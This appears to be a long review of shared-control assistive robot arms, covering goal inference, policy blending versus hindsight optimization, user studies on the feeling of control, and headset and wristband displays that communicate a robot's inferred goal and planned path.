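| Opening a cabinet | 93.0 | 60.4 | 183.5 |

Overall, Point and Go was 31 per cent faster than standard modes, with 33 per cent fewer mode switches and 41 per cent fewer pauses. The learned system did well with the banana but badly with the harder tasks, so removing modes altogether isn't necessarily an improvement. Participants did not rate mistakes as significantly easier to undo with Point and Go than with standard modes, and some missed being able to move the hand straight sideways.

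Wang and colleagues also criticise mode-switching assistance that needs to know the user's goal or a list of possible goals, which is hard to provide in a real kitchen. Their system needs neither and changes mode only when the user asks, but the user can still forget which mode it is in. In rotation mode, the hand returns to its starting angle if the user lets go of the joystick, so to keep a new angle the user must leave the mode while still holding the joystick over. That may be difficult for someone with weak hands, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's physical abilities could affect how well this kind of control works. They have not yet tested the system at home with people who use these arms every day.

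## Robot arms that infer the goal and help without saying so

If an arm only chooses the control mode, the user still has to control all of its movement. Many research arms also do part of the moving, towards the goal they infer. The level of confidence a robot needs before it starts helping affects how much work it saves and how much of its help the user can notice.

### Waiting until one goal is likely

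A common design mixes the user's command with the robot's, where α is the robot's share. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) called this policy blending (a policy is a rule that picks a command for each situation) and showed that many older kinds of help fit the same formula. For example, when an arm completes the grasp by itself once its hand is close to the object, α jumps from 0 to 1.

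The robot first has to predict the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a method that compares the hand's route so far with the direct route to each object. A simpler method, which they call "amnesic" because it ignores where the hand came from, chooses the object nearest the hand. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the user has moved the hand 30 centimetres and is now 20 from the cup and 25 from the tissue. The cup was 35 centimetres from the starting point and the tissue 52. A route to the cup would include a detour of 15 centimetres (30 + 20 − 35), and a route to the tissue a detour of only 3 (30 + 25 − 52). The tissue is therefore the better guess, even though the cup is nearer.

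Dragan and Srinivasa then make α depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One measure they propose is

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20 centimetres, the robot has no confidence until the hand is that close, and a confidence of 0.5 at 10 centimetres. A timid robot helps little even when it is confident, and an aggressive one helps a lot even when it isn't. In a study with eight people, who steered the robot's arm by moving their own, aggressive help came out better on hard tasks, while opinions were split on easier ones.

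### Helping before the goal is clear

On a crowded table, the robot may not be confident about any goal until the hand has almost arrived, and until then a blending robot gives little or no help. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, avoid the wait by helping towards all the likely goals at once. For each possible movement, the robot estimates how much it would still cost to reach each goal afterwards. It weights those costs by its belief in each goal and picks the movement with the lowest total:

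expected cost(movement) = Σ b(g) × cost(movement, g)

An exact calculation would also have to account for everything the robot might learn later, which is impractical for an arm that updates its movement 50 times a second. Hindsight optimization avoids this by assuming that the user's goal will become known right after the next movement. A robot using this method therefore never moves just to learn more about the goal, unlike the arm that Gopinath and colleagues designed to make the user's next input informative.

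Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, and the tissue is equally far ahead and to the right. Moving towards either one takes the hand 8 centimetres forward and 6 sideways each second. When the robot's belief in each is 0.5, the sideways movements cancel out and it moves the hand straight ahead. When its belief in the cup reaches 0.60, it also moves the hand left at 1.2 centimetres a second, and at 0.84 the leftward speed is 4.1 centimetres a second. The blending robot in the earlier cup and tissue example did nothing until its belief passed 0.8.

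This robot adds its own movement to the user's without scaling down the user's command, so the arm moves even when the user gives no command.

### What the user can feel

The joystick doesn't push back in either design, so the user has to work out what the robot is doing from the arm's movement. A blended arm at first responds like an unassisted one. Later, usually close to an object, the hand turns or slides in ways the user didn't command, and pushing the joystick sideways moves it less than before. Someone concentrating on the object could easily miss the change.

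With hindsight optimization, the arm assists from the start, so users soon notice that it is helping. They can't tell which object it is helping them reach, because the same movement can serve several goals. A light could show when a blending robot starts to steer, but hindsight optimization has no such moment, so a display would have to show how probable the robot considers each goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, name "legibility of behavior" among the challenges for a robot that shares control. A legible arm would show its goal through its motion, which suits a robot that has settled on one goal. It is harder to see how the early help from hindsight optimization could be legible, since its advantage is that it comes before the robot has committed to a goal.

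### Faster help that people did not always prefer

Javdani and colleagues compared the two designs in two studies. In one, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with each design. The researchers called the designs "method1" and "method2" and explained nothing about them.

Participants were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and used the joystick significantly less. They noticed that they were faster but still leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization). They also rated their willingness to use blending higher, at 4.9 compared with 4.1. With only ten people, neither the preference nor the difference in willingness was statistically significant, but participants felt significantly more in control with blending.

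One participant had learned to work faster with hindsight optimization but said "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Another complained that it did unexpected things. The designs differed less in participants' ratings of whether the robot did what they wanted, so some participants seem to have got the movement they wanted without feeling that they had made it.

In the recordings, some participants who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards their object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests that it was taking a different route from the one they intended. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, the 2015 paper on the method, also describes users as torn between keeping control and finishing quickly.

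For the other study, the researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and analysed the results of 22. Participants used a joystick with three control modes to position a fork, held by a Kinova arm, above one of three bites of food. The robot then speared the bite. Participants made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself. They knew that the robot might help or take over, but not how.

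Participants succeeded significantly more often with hindsight optimization than with direct control or blending, and took 18.5 seconds on average. The blending robot gave no help for 69 per cent of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start helping. By then, participants had usually done the hardest part, switching between modes to point the fork downwards. Hindsight optimization could turn the fork straight away because all three bites required it, and 8 of the 22 participants never switched modes when using it.

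This time, participants significantly preferred hindsight optimization to blending. But they felt less in control with each increase in autonomy, from direct control to blending to hindsight optimization to full autonomy. On average they ranked direct control above both blending and full autonomy, but those differences could be due to chance. One participant said that full autonomy was fastest and easiest but "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Javdani and colleagues think people give up control more willingly when doing so spares them tedious mode switches, which fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding about hard tasks.

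Hindsight optimization could also interfere with fine adjustments. The robot sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite, and when a participant tried to correct the fork, the robot kept moving it back. Some participants managed the correction anyway. Javdani and colleagues think this is why hindsight optimization succeeded slightly more often than full autonomy, although that difference could be due to chance.

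What participants blamed for failures also varied with the type of control. Of the eight whose autonomous attempts failed, five commented on the algorithm. Of the 19 who failed under direct control, only two commented on their own performance, and others blamed the system or the joystick. Under shared control, participants did not blame the algorithm. Perhaps they were more forgiving when they had contributed to the result, but they may also have been unable to tell whether the mistake was theirs or the algorithm's.

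Neither study showed participants which goal the robot had inferred, so we can't tell from the results whether people disliked losing control or disliked not knowing what the arm was doing. One participant in the grasping study came to slightly prefer hindsight optimization after learning how it behaved, and Javdani and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have changed some preferences.

### A robot that tries to change the user's mind

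Both designs assume that the user has chosen the right goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* describes an arm that sometimes steers towards a different goal. The task is to clear two bottles from a table, and the robot has information that one is the better choice, perhaps because the other is too heavy.

The robot estimates the user's adaptability, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal when they see it heading there. The estimate falls if the user keeps pushing towards their own bottle while the robot moves towards the other, and rises if they start pushing the same way as the robot. The robot keeps moving towards its own goal when the estimate is high and switches to the user's goal when it is low.

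In the experiment, the better bottle had a reward of 11 and the other a reward of 10, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the user and the robot clearly disagreed. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, reaching the better bottle is worth at most three steps of disagreement.

The penalty depends on how clear the disagreement is to the user. The robot multiplies it by the probability, from the user's viewpoint, that its last movement was towards the other goal. A move straight ahead fits both bottles equally well, so the penalty is 0.16 instead of 0.32. A robot heading for the bottle the user doesn't want therefore receives a smaller penalty for ambiguous movements than for clear ones, the reverse of what legible motion requires. In simulations, even a user who never adapted sometimes ended up with the robot's bottle. Such a user might push straight ahead at first, and the hand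 was already close to the robot's choice by the time the robot inferred that the user would not adapt.

The joystick never moves this arm directly. When the robot is confident that it and the user are heading for the same bottle, it copies the user's input, so the arm behaves as if the user were in full control. When they disagree, the robot can make its own movement instead. The arm can therefore stop following the joystick without any signal, which is an indirect mode change.

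The researchers asked 51 people which bottle they wanted first, then set the robot to treat the other bottle as the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots: one that always went to its own bottle, one that always helped with the user's choice, and one that adapted.

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went to the robot's bottle on the last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed their choice changed bottles, so people changed their minds mostly because of the robot's behaviour. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 on average, which was significantly higher than for the robot that ignored them but not significantly different from the robot that followed their choice.

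The researchers told participants using the adaptive robot that it "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Participants could also see where the arm was going. The paper does not report that the researchers told them why the other bottle was better, or that the robot was estimating how easily they would give in. Some who switched may have assumed the robot had a good reason, and others may simply have stopped fighting the joystick, but high trust ratings don't distinguish between the two.

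The trust comparison has another weakness. The researchers gave the same warning to people whose robot followed their choice, but apparently not to those whose robot always ignored it. By Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, people who have been warned that the robot may not follow their choice are not confused when it doesn't. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have come from the warning rather than the robot's adaptation.

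### When two good commands make a bad one

A robot that blends its commands with the user's can steer towards the wrong bottle, but it can also make a movement that neither of them would choose. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that the blending rule itself is flawed. It works as if the user and the robot each had only one plan, so when there are several reasonable routes, it can combine two safe commands into one that causes a collision.

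Suppose a vase stands 20 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, with the cup behind it. The hand has to be 8 centimetres to one side to get past. The user steers around the left, while the robot has planned an equally good route around the right. Both commands move the hand 10 centimetres forward and 6 sideways each second. Either command alone would take the hand 12 centimetres to the side in the two seconds it takes to reach the vase. If the robot's share is 0.4, the sideways speed is

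0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 centimetres a second to the left

and the hand is only 2.4 centimetres off centre when it hits the vase. Any constant share between about 0.17 and 0.83 leads to a collision.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, except in contrived cases, a user can always free a stuck arm that blends their commands with its own. But the arm can still hit a vase on the way. Hindsight optimization can in principle avoid such collisions, because the robot takes the user's command into account before choosing its own movement. In Javdani and colleagues' studies, however, the robot's cost function depended only on its distance from the goal, so it didn't penalize hitting a vase.

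Trautman says this kind of disagreement can surprise the user, and compares it to mode confusion in aircraft. The two are not quite the same, since a user can know exactly what the robot intends and still disagree with it. His argument implies that the blended command would still lead into the vase even if a display showed the user's route, the robot's route and α with perfect accuracy.

But a user who sees on the display that the robot plans to go right can steer right too, and then the two commands agree. On Liu and colleagues' arm, which takes over when the user lets go, releasing the joystick might also work. Someone without a display sees only that the arm isn't going as far left as they are pushing it. They would naturally push harder, but even at 10 centimetres a second to the left, the hand would be only 7.2 centimetres off centre and would still hit the vase. So a display could prevent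 the collision, but only if the user gives way to a robot meant to help them.

Trautman would replace blending with generalized shared control. The computer considers several possible routes for the user, the robot and any moving obstacles, and chooses the most probable combination. In the vase example, the robot would keep the left-hand route as an alternative, and the user's push would lead the computer to choose it. Trautman supports this with proofs and thought experiments, not tests with users. The method needs a model of how the user's and the robot's plans depend on each other, which engineers have to approximate.

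Generalized shared control could still surprise people. In one of Trautman's examples, a driver looks up from a phone, panics and jerks the wheel, and the car does not carry out the command because it would lead into oncoming traffic. That is safer than obeying, but the driver knows only that the steering did not respond, much like the BMW test driver whose accelerator did nothing. Even with better rules for combining commands, people still need to be told what the machine is doing.

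### Help and the feeling of control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling events through their own actions, changes with the robot's share of control. Twenty-four people steered a Kinova arm to a can of tomato paste. The can was the only goal and the robot knew it, so it did not have to infer the goal. The arm moved only when the participant used the joystick, and the robot influenced only the direction.

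The researchers set the robot's share of control to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants which. They then asked how much participants agreed with statements such as that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". As the robot's share rose, participants' sense of agency fell and the arm tended to take a shorter path. The correlation between agency and path length was 0.52, but the robot's share affected both, so this doesn't mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly. In some trials with a high share, the path was close to the shortest possible and participants still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

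These participants' sense of agency fell even though they knew the robot's goal and the researchers had used a diagram to explain how the two commands were combined. This suggests that hidden goals were not the only cause of the loss of control in Javdani and colleagues' studies. Showing users the inferred goal might keep them from being taken to the wrong object, but it might not restore their feeling of control.

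Collier and colleagues also tested whether people notice how much the robot is helping. Participants did the task twice in a row and judged which time the robot had helped more. When the robot's share differed by 0.2 or more between the two, most answered correctly, but when it differed by 0.1, most thought the robot had helped equally both times. A share that rises gradually during a single reach, as it can on Liu and colleagues' arm, might be even harder to notice, but this experiment didn't test that.

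In another part of the study, participants set the robot's share with a dial, while a screen showed the current value. The average share was around 0.5, the dial's starting value, in 54 per cent of 192 trials. It was close to 1 in about 20 per cent and 0 in only 5 per cent. In two-thirds of trials, participants didn't touch the dial once they had started. Some may have wanted an even split, but others may have been too busy steering to change it. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much mental effort. If so, it would also be less useful to someone who finds a joystick tiring. They caution that people with disabilities may experience agency differently, so the results may not apply to them.

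Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) review research on shared autonomy in healthcare in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. They conclude that systems cause frustration and reduce trust when they are opaque or unpredictable, or when they often override users without a clear reason. They also think a robot's help can feel like an extension of the user's will when it infers the goal accurately. Collier and colleagues' results suggest that this is too optimistic, because their robot always had the right goal and people still felt less in control. But Collier and colleagues also cite studies in which more automation increased the sense of agency, so the effect probably depends on the kind of help.

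Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor part of the user's sense of agency by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement, which is about 24 degrees in the vase example. In their study, larger angles went with a lower sense of agency, so a robot could reduce its share of control whenever the angle grew. However, a large angle can mean either that the robot has inferred the wrong goal or that the user is steering badly and needs help, and the robot should reduce its share only in the first case.

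## A headset that shows the inferred goal and the planned path

Users can tell a wrong inference from their own bad steering if they can see which goal the robot has inferred. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) showed people this information in a headset and tested whether they then let the robot do more of the work.

They suspected that people often resist help that makes them more efficient partly because they don't understand what the robot is trying to do.

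### Several grasps for one object

The robot was a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and it stood at a table with four objects. It inferred which object the user wanted and how the user wanted to grasp it, such as taking a mug by the handle or from above. To do this, it used a hidden Markov model, which uses a series of observations, in this case the user's commands, to estimate something that can't be observed directly.

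A hand that is going for the handle moves differently from one that is coming down from above. If the robot knew only one grasp per object, a user who preferred another could seem to be heading for something else. So the robot scored each command by how much closer it brought the hand to each grasp, assumed a noisily rational user, and added up the results for each object:

P(object) = Σ P(grasp), over all the grasps of that object

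In a made-up example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.32 to grasping the mug by its handle and 0.24 to grasping it from above. These add up to 0.56, so the mug is more likely than not to be the goal, even though neither grasp is above 0.5.

The model also needs a probability that the user changes their mind from one moment to the next. Brooks and Szafir set this at 1 per cent for switching to another grasp of the same object and at zero for switching objects. Zero suits an experiment in which the researchers name the object, but if a user at home changed their mind, their new input would have to outweigh all the evidence they had already given. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, identify runaway confidence in a goal as a problem with shared autonomy and propose an adjustment to limit it.

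Once an object passed 50 per cent, the robot began to steer towards it, following a grasp that an expert had demonstrated. The grasp was stored as two or three keypoints for the hand to pass through. From then on the robot's share of control, α, stayed at a fixed value. The robot's starting to steer is an indirect mode change, as in the example of the cup and the tissue.

### A sphere and a row of grippers

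The user wore a HoloLens, the headset that Zolotas and colleagues had used with their wheelchair. When an object's estimated probability of being the goal passed 50 per cent, a sphere appeared around it. The sphere serves the same purpose as a cockpit's mode annunciator, but it appears on the table, where the user is already looking, rather than on a separate panel.

In one version, the headset also displayed images of the gripper at each remaining keypoint to show the user the robot's planned route. Unlike the path in the wheelchair headset, this route is the robot's own, and the arm may not follow it because the user's commands also affect its motion.

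Brooks and Szafir meant the sphere to make the robot's goal legible and the grippers to make its movement predictable. People who know what the arm is going to pick up may still be surprised by how it gets there.

### What 27 people did with it

Brooks and Szafir divided 27 people into three groups of nine. One group saw no display of the robot's intentions, one saw the sphere, and one saw the sphere and the grippers. All three groups wore the headset because it also showed a letter identifying the next object to pick up.

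After a tutorial and two minutes of practice, participants used a PlayStation controller to pick up each of the four objects, with one mode for moving the robot's hand and one for turning it. They did this first without help and then with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99, in random order. With α at 0.25, if the user lets go, the arm moves at a quarter of the speed the robot would choose on its own. At 0.99, the user's commands hardly move the arm, but the robot still uses them to infer the goal.

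Participants needed fewer control actions per grasp as the help got stronger: 89 without help, 85 with α at 0.25, 65 at 0.5 and 44 at 0.99. The reductions at 0.5 and 0.99 were significant. The unassisted round always came first, so practice may account for some of the reduction. It probably doesn't account for much, because the weakest help came as late on average as the stronger levels and barely reduced the number of actions.

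Brooks and Szafir mainly wanted to know whether people would let the robot move without their input. They measured the share of each successful grasp during which the participant gave no input, and called it acceptance of assistance. After each round, participants also rated how predictable and understandable the robot's movement was, from 1 to 5, and filled in a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100.

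| What the headset showed | Time without input | Predictability | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the robot's intentions | 32.7% | 2.22 | 63.1 |
| Goal | 38.8% | 2.26 | 64.7 |
| Goal and path | 58.2% | 3.15 | 77.0 |

The group that saw both the goal and the path gave significantly less input than the group without a display, and found the robot significantly more predictable. The group that saw only the goal did not differ significantly from the group without a display on either measure. The displays had no significant effect on usability, although the 14-point gap was large enough that a bigger study might have confirmed it.

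The middle row is weak evidence that showing the goal does nothing. With nine people per group, the published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points in time without input to a rise of about 23 when the sphere appears. Brooks and Szafir compared each display only with no display, not with the other one. Calculated from their figures, the 19-point gap between the two displays would be significant on its own, but not after the usual correction for comparing three groups with one another.

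### Why a correct detour looks like a mistake

There is still good reason to expect a path to help more than a goal. Brooks and Szafir point out that an arm sometimes has to move away from an object to reach it, for example because a joint is at the end of its range.

Suppose the mug is on the left and the arm has to swing to the right first. Without a display, the user sees the arm move right and has to wonder whether the robot has picked the wrong object. With the sphere on the mug, the user knows that the inference is right, but the arm is still moving the wrong way, so it looks as if the robot can't steer. The movement makes sense only when the user can see the grippers curving out to the right and back to the mug.

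A user who doesn't see the route will probably push left. The robot counts each push towards the mug as further evidence that the user wants the mug, so it continues with the detour. With α at 0.5, two equal and opposite commands cancel out and the arm stops. The sphere correctly stays on the mug throughout, because the user and the robot agree about the goal and disagree only about the route, as in Trautman's vase example.

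This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since Brooks and Szafir did not compare grasps that involved a detour with grasps that didn't. They say further work would have to confirm that users need both kinds of information. Another possible explanation is that users could often infer the goal from the arm's direction, since the four objects were spread out over the table. A sphere would have given the user more information in Liu and colleagues' layout, where two objects lay in nearly the same direction. But it wouldn't have helped the participants in Kronhardt and colleagues' study who found the robot's movement unpredictable.

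None of the groups saw the path without the goal. Separating the two would be hard on a robot arm, because a path drawn all the way to the mug also reveals the goal. The headset could show only the next few centimetres of the path, but then the user wouldn't see in advance that the arm will come back from its detour.

The closest thing to a path-only test is a driving study. For the master's thesis *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback*, Labrujere (2020) had 24 people drive a simulator whose steering wheel guided them past slower cars. The guidance began to overtake either early, 12.5 seconds before a collision would have occurred, or late, 4.7 seconds before. Drivers had either the force on the wheel alone, the force and the intended path drawn on the road, or both of these and the limits of what the car could safely do.

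Labrujere expected that showing drivers the path would make them go along with the guidance. They liked seeing the path, and most preferred the fullest display, but they resisted the guidance about as much as before. They could see that the guidance would steer them to overtake early, and some presumably still wanted to overtake late. Every driver had to pass the car in front, so there was no goal to infer, and the result is weak evidence about users who are unsure of the robot's goal. It does show that people can accept a system more readily without complying with it more.

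Showing a robot arm's planned path in a headset helps people judge what the arm is about to do when they aren't steering it. *ROS2MR* (2026) describes an experiment by Rosen and colleagues in which 32 people judged whether a planned arm movement would hit something. They were faster and more accurate with a headset than with a desktop screen.

### What idle hands mean

Brooks and Szafir treat time without input as a sign that the user is willing to hand over control, though a user may leave the joystick still for other reasons. The measure is sensible because assistive arms are meant to spare people work, and it records behavior rather than self-reports.

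Brooks and Szafir's controller also had two modes, so some of the idle time was probably spent switching between them, as in Herlant and colleagues' study. This may partly explain why the group without a display was idle for a third of the time. Anyone who stopped to study the route shown by the grippers would also have been idle. A user with a motor impairment might let go because they are tired.

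Javdani and colleagues' grasping study suggests that a user who lets go doesn't necessarily like the arrangement. Collier and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who could adjust the help themselves chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

A more serious problem is that the measure doesn't distinguish between trust that the robot has earned and trust that it hasn't. Overall idle time mixes the times when the inference is right with the times when it is wrong:

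idle time = r × (idle time when the inference is right) + (1 − r) × (idle time when it is wrong)

Suppose the inference is right 90 per cent of the time (r = 0.9). One user is idle for 64 per cent of the time when the robot is right and steers constantly when it is wrong, so they are idle for 58 per cent of the time overall. Another is idle for 58 per cent of the time whether the robot is right or wrong. Both get the same score, but the second user isn't checking the robot and will sooner or later end up with the wrong object.

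Brooks and Szafir did not report idle time separately for right and wrong inferences. In principle they could have, because they had told each participant which object to pick up. They also counted only successful grasps, which leaves out the cases where misplaced trust would have done the most harm. There were few failures of any kind, and only one participant used up all four attempts at an object, so letting go of the controls was usually the right thing to do in this experiment.

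Brooks and Szafir's robot updated its estimate of the goal only after the user acted, so while the user was idle the inferred goal stayed the same, right or wrong. This makes over-reliance worse, because a user who has stopped steering gives the robot no evidence against a wrong inference. Aronson and Short note more generally that people change their behaviour when they have assistance, which conflicts with some of these methods' assumptions about users.

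A better test would deliberately make the robot infer the wrong goal and measure how long the user takes to notice. Zolotas and Demiris came closer to this with the wheelchair headset, finding that it helped drivers recover faster from adverse events linked to a mismatch between the driver's model and the chair's.

### A button instead of a still joystick

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to have the user accept help explicitly. Walker, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Explicit-Input Assistance for Teleoperation in Clutter*, displayed the robot's suggestion on a screen as a "ghost gripper", a translucent copy of the gripper placed where it would grasp the block. The arm moved there only while the user held down a button. Doing nothing therefore never counted as accepting help, and only the user could switch between the two modes.

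Twenty people used a simulated arm to pull coloured blocks out of a cluttered pile and stack them. They worked without help, with suggestions that the robot inferred from the hand's recent movement, and with suggestions based only on where the gripper was pointing. Both kinds of suggestion appeared as ghost images. People preferred the pointing version, failed at fewer grasps with it and reported a lower workload, but completion times did not clearly differ among the three versions.

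So showing people the inferred goal and asking for their consent was not enough. The robot often infers the wrong goal in a pile of blocks, and Walker and colleagues write that users then change how they steer to signal their goal, usually with a mistaken idea of how the robot will interpret it. With pointing, they could see at once how to change the suggestion. In this version, the ghost shows what the robot will do, and the user already knows why.

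*Casper* (2025) describes a robot that also waits for consent. It uses AI models that interpret images and language to infer what the user is trying to do, and carries out the task by itself once the user confirms. In the paper's own tests, the robot succeeded more often than earlier kinds of assistance and put less mental load on users. But each wrong inference interrupts the user with a request for confirmation. In a comparison with 12 people in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), users complained that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The developers of a rival system ran that comparison, and 11 of the 12 people preferred the rival system.

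San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025), in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, compared showing users the robot's interpretation with asking them directly. Twenty-four people wearing a newer HoloLens built structures from toy blocks, and a robot across the table held some of the pieces. If someone looked at one of its pieces for 0.6 seconds, the robot inferred that they wanted it, and a sound confirmed that it had identified the piece. In the version with the most information, users also had to tell the robot to start moving. They preferred the middle version, which showed them how the robot had interpreted their gaze and let it act without asking, though a wrong block delayed them by only a few seconds.

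### Newer evidence on showing only the goal

The study by Belsare and colleagues is the closest to a new test of the sphere. Their system marked the inferred object with a box on a tablet or announced it over headphones, but did not show a path. Unlike Brooks and Szafir's participants, all 25 of theirs tried every version, which makes differences between versions easier to detect.

In one task, people put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the other, they sorted three pieces of rubbish from a table with six objects into recycling bins. In both tasks, the robot's inferred goal was correct for significantly more of the time when people could see or hear it. Trust rose less reliably. In the recycling task, the box round a single object raised it from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Trust also rose in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, but that increase was not significant after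 correction for multiple comparisons. People found the tablet more helpful than speech for understanding the robot's plan.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because the two studies measured different things. Belsare and colleagues measured how often the robot was right, which improves when users notice a wrong inference and steer more clearly. Brooks and Szafir measured how often people let go. Seeing the goal may be enough for people to correct a wrong inference, but they may need to see the path before they let the robot act on a correct one. However, *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) reports that people gave less input when a screen showed how strongly the robot believed in each goal, without showing a path, so seeing the goal may also affect how often people let go.

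The arm also had fewer ways to surprise Belsare and colleagues' participants. Their joysticks moved the hand but didn't turn it, and a robot that mostly moves a hand in straight lines needs few detours. Showing the planned path would probably matter more with an arm that has to twist and reach around things.

People with motor impairments may want other information. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes a project that began with interviews and observation in people's homes. The participants wanted time alone without a caregiver, but they were wary of failures by fully autonomous robots and wanted to be in control at all times. The resulting system uses arrows in Google Glass, a small display worn like spectacles, to suggest a useful direction of movement, and the user drives the arm in that direction with head movements. The arrows show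 only what the user's next movement will do, not the goal or the whole path. The arm waits for that movement, so a lack of input always means that it should stay where it is.

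## A wristband that calls the user when the robot is unsure

A sphere on a mug or an arrow in smart glasses helps only someone who is looking that way. A user who expects the robot to manage may let go of the joystick, turn to the television and miss the moment when the robot needs help, as pilots miss labels that change while they are looking elsewhere. Mullen and colleagues designed their system for this user, combining a headset for when the user is watching the arm with a wristband for when they aren't.

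### Intent and inference

Mullen and colleagues distinguish a robot's intent, meaning what it currently plans to do, from its inference, which also includes the alternatives and how likely each one is. Suppose a robot is carrying a coffee cup to one of two shelves. It intends to use the lower shelf whether it puts the probability of that goal at 0.51 or 0.99. Brooks and Szafir's sphere, which appears once an object's probability passes 50 per cent, would look the same at both values, even though the user should keep steering at 0.51 and could leave the room at 0.99.

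The headset therefore shows a path from the robot's hand to every candidate goal, with spheres marking points along the way and arrows showing how the hand will turn. As the belief b(g) in a goal falls towards 0, its path fades until it is invisible, and as the belief rises towards 1, the path turns from dull grey to bright orange. At the start of the task, the user sees equally dull paths to all the shelves and knows that the robot needs to be taught only which shelf to choose.

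Mullen and colleagues call this passive feedback, because it is visible but does nothing to attract attention, whereas active feedback interrupts the user. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, explain why the two suit different senses. A planned path is spatial, so people understand it best when they see it where the robot will move. An alert has no location and has to reach people wherever they are looking, so sound or touch suits it better.

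The wristband fits like a watch. When the robot needs help, a small motor tightens a cord to squeeze the user's wrist. Six vibrating motors around the band can also suggest which way to push. Vibration at the top and bottom of the wrist prompts the user to push up or down, and vibration at the sides prompts the user to push left or right.

### When to call

A wristband that squeezed whenever the robot was unsure would go off at the start of every task. Mullen and colleagues wanted it to squeeze only when the uncertainty mattered, so they adapted an idea from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018). A critical state is a situation where the choice of action matters a lot. A car on an empty motorway can speed up or drift slightly without consequence, but when the car in front brakes hard, only one response will do. Huang and colleagues showed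 people a machine's critical states before they used it, so that they would know when to take over.

Mullen and colleagues check for critical states while the arm is moving:

C = Σ b(g) × [Q(best movement for g) − Q(robot's movement)]

Q is the score the robot also uses to infer the goal. In this study, it is minus the squared distance left to goal g. The bracket measures how much worse the robot's movement is for that goal than a movement straight towards it. The computer weights this difference by the belief in each goal and adds up the results. If C passes a threshold, the band squeezes.

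The robot's own movement is a compromise between the goals. With this Q, it heads for their average position, weighted by belief, so with two equally likely shelves it aims for the gap between them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one shelf is 20 centimetres above the hand and the other 20 centimetres below, and that the robot moves 1 centimetre at a time. At a belief of 0.5 in each, it goes straight ahead, and C works out at twice the difference between the direct distance to a shelf and the distance straight ahead:

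| Distance straight ahead | Direct distance to either shelf | C |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cm | 101 cm | 4 |
| 48 cm | 52 cm | 8 |
| 21 cm | 29 cm | 16 |

When the hand is 99 centimetres away, the paths to the two shelves are almost the same, so going straight ahead works well whichever shelf the user wants. At 21 centimetres the paths have diverged, and going straight ahead suits neither shelf. With a threshold of 15, the band squeezes when the hand is about 23 centimetres away. If the user's steering has already raised the robot's belief that they want the lower shelf to 0.9, C is only about 5 at 21 centimetres, so the band doesn't squeeze.

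The threshold also affects how much time the user has to respond. If the hand moves at 10 centimetres a second, a call at 23 centimetres gives them just over two seconds to look up and push the joystick. Halving the threshold would bring the call forward to about 51 centimetres and give them five seconds, but it would also produce more unnecessary calls, because the user was about to steer anyway.

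### Up or down?

Once the state is critical, the computer chooses which way to vibrate. It considers each prompt in turn, assumes that the user will answer with one of the two directions it suggests, and works out how much the answer is likely to reveal about the goal:

gain(prompt) = Σ b(g) × P(answer | prompt, g) × log₂ [P(answer | prompt, g) / P(answer | prompt)]

The sum runs over both answers and all the goals. This is mutual information, which Gopinath, Thompson and Argall used to choose a control mode. Here it determines only the suggestion, and the user can still push the joystick any way they like.

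When two shelves, one above the other, are equally likely, only a push up or down shows which one the user wants. The band therefore vibrates at the top and bottom. When the user pushes down, the path to the upper shelf fades and the path to the lower one turns orange.

Now suppose there are four possible places, at the left and right of each shelf. The robot gives the lower shelf a probability of 0.9 but is evenly split between left and right. An up-or-down answer would provide only 0.47 bits, because the robot could nearly have guessed it, while a left-or-right answer would provide a full bit, so the band vibrates at the sides.

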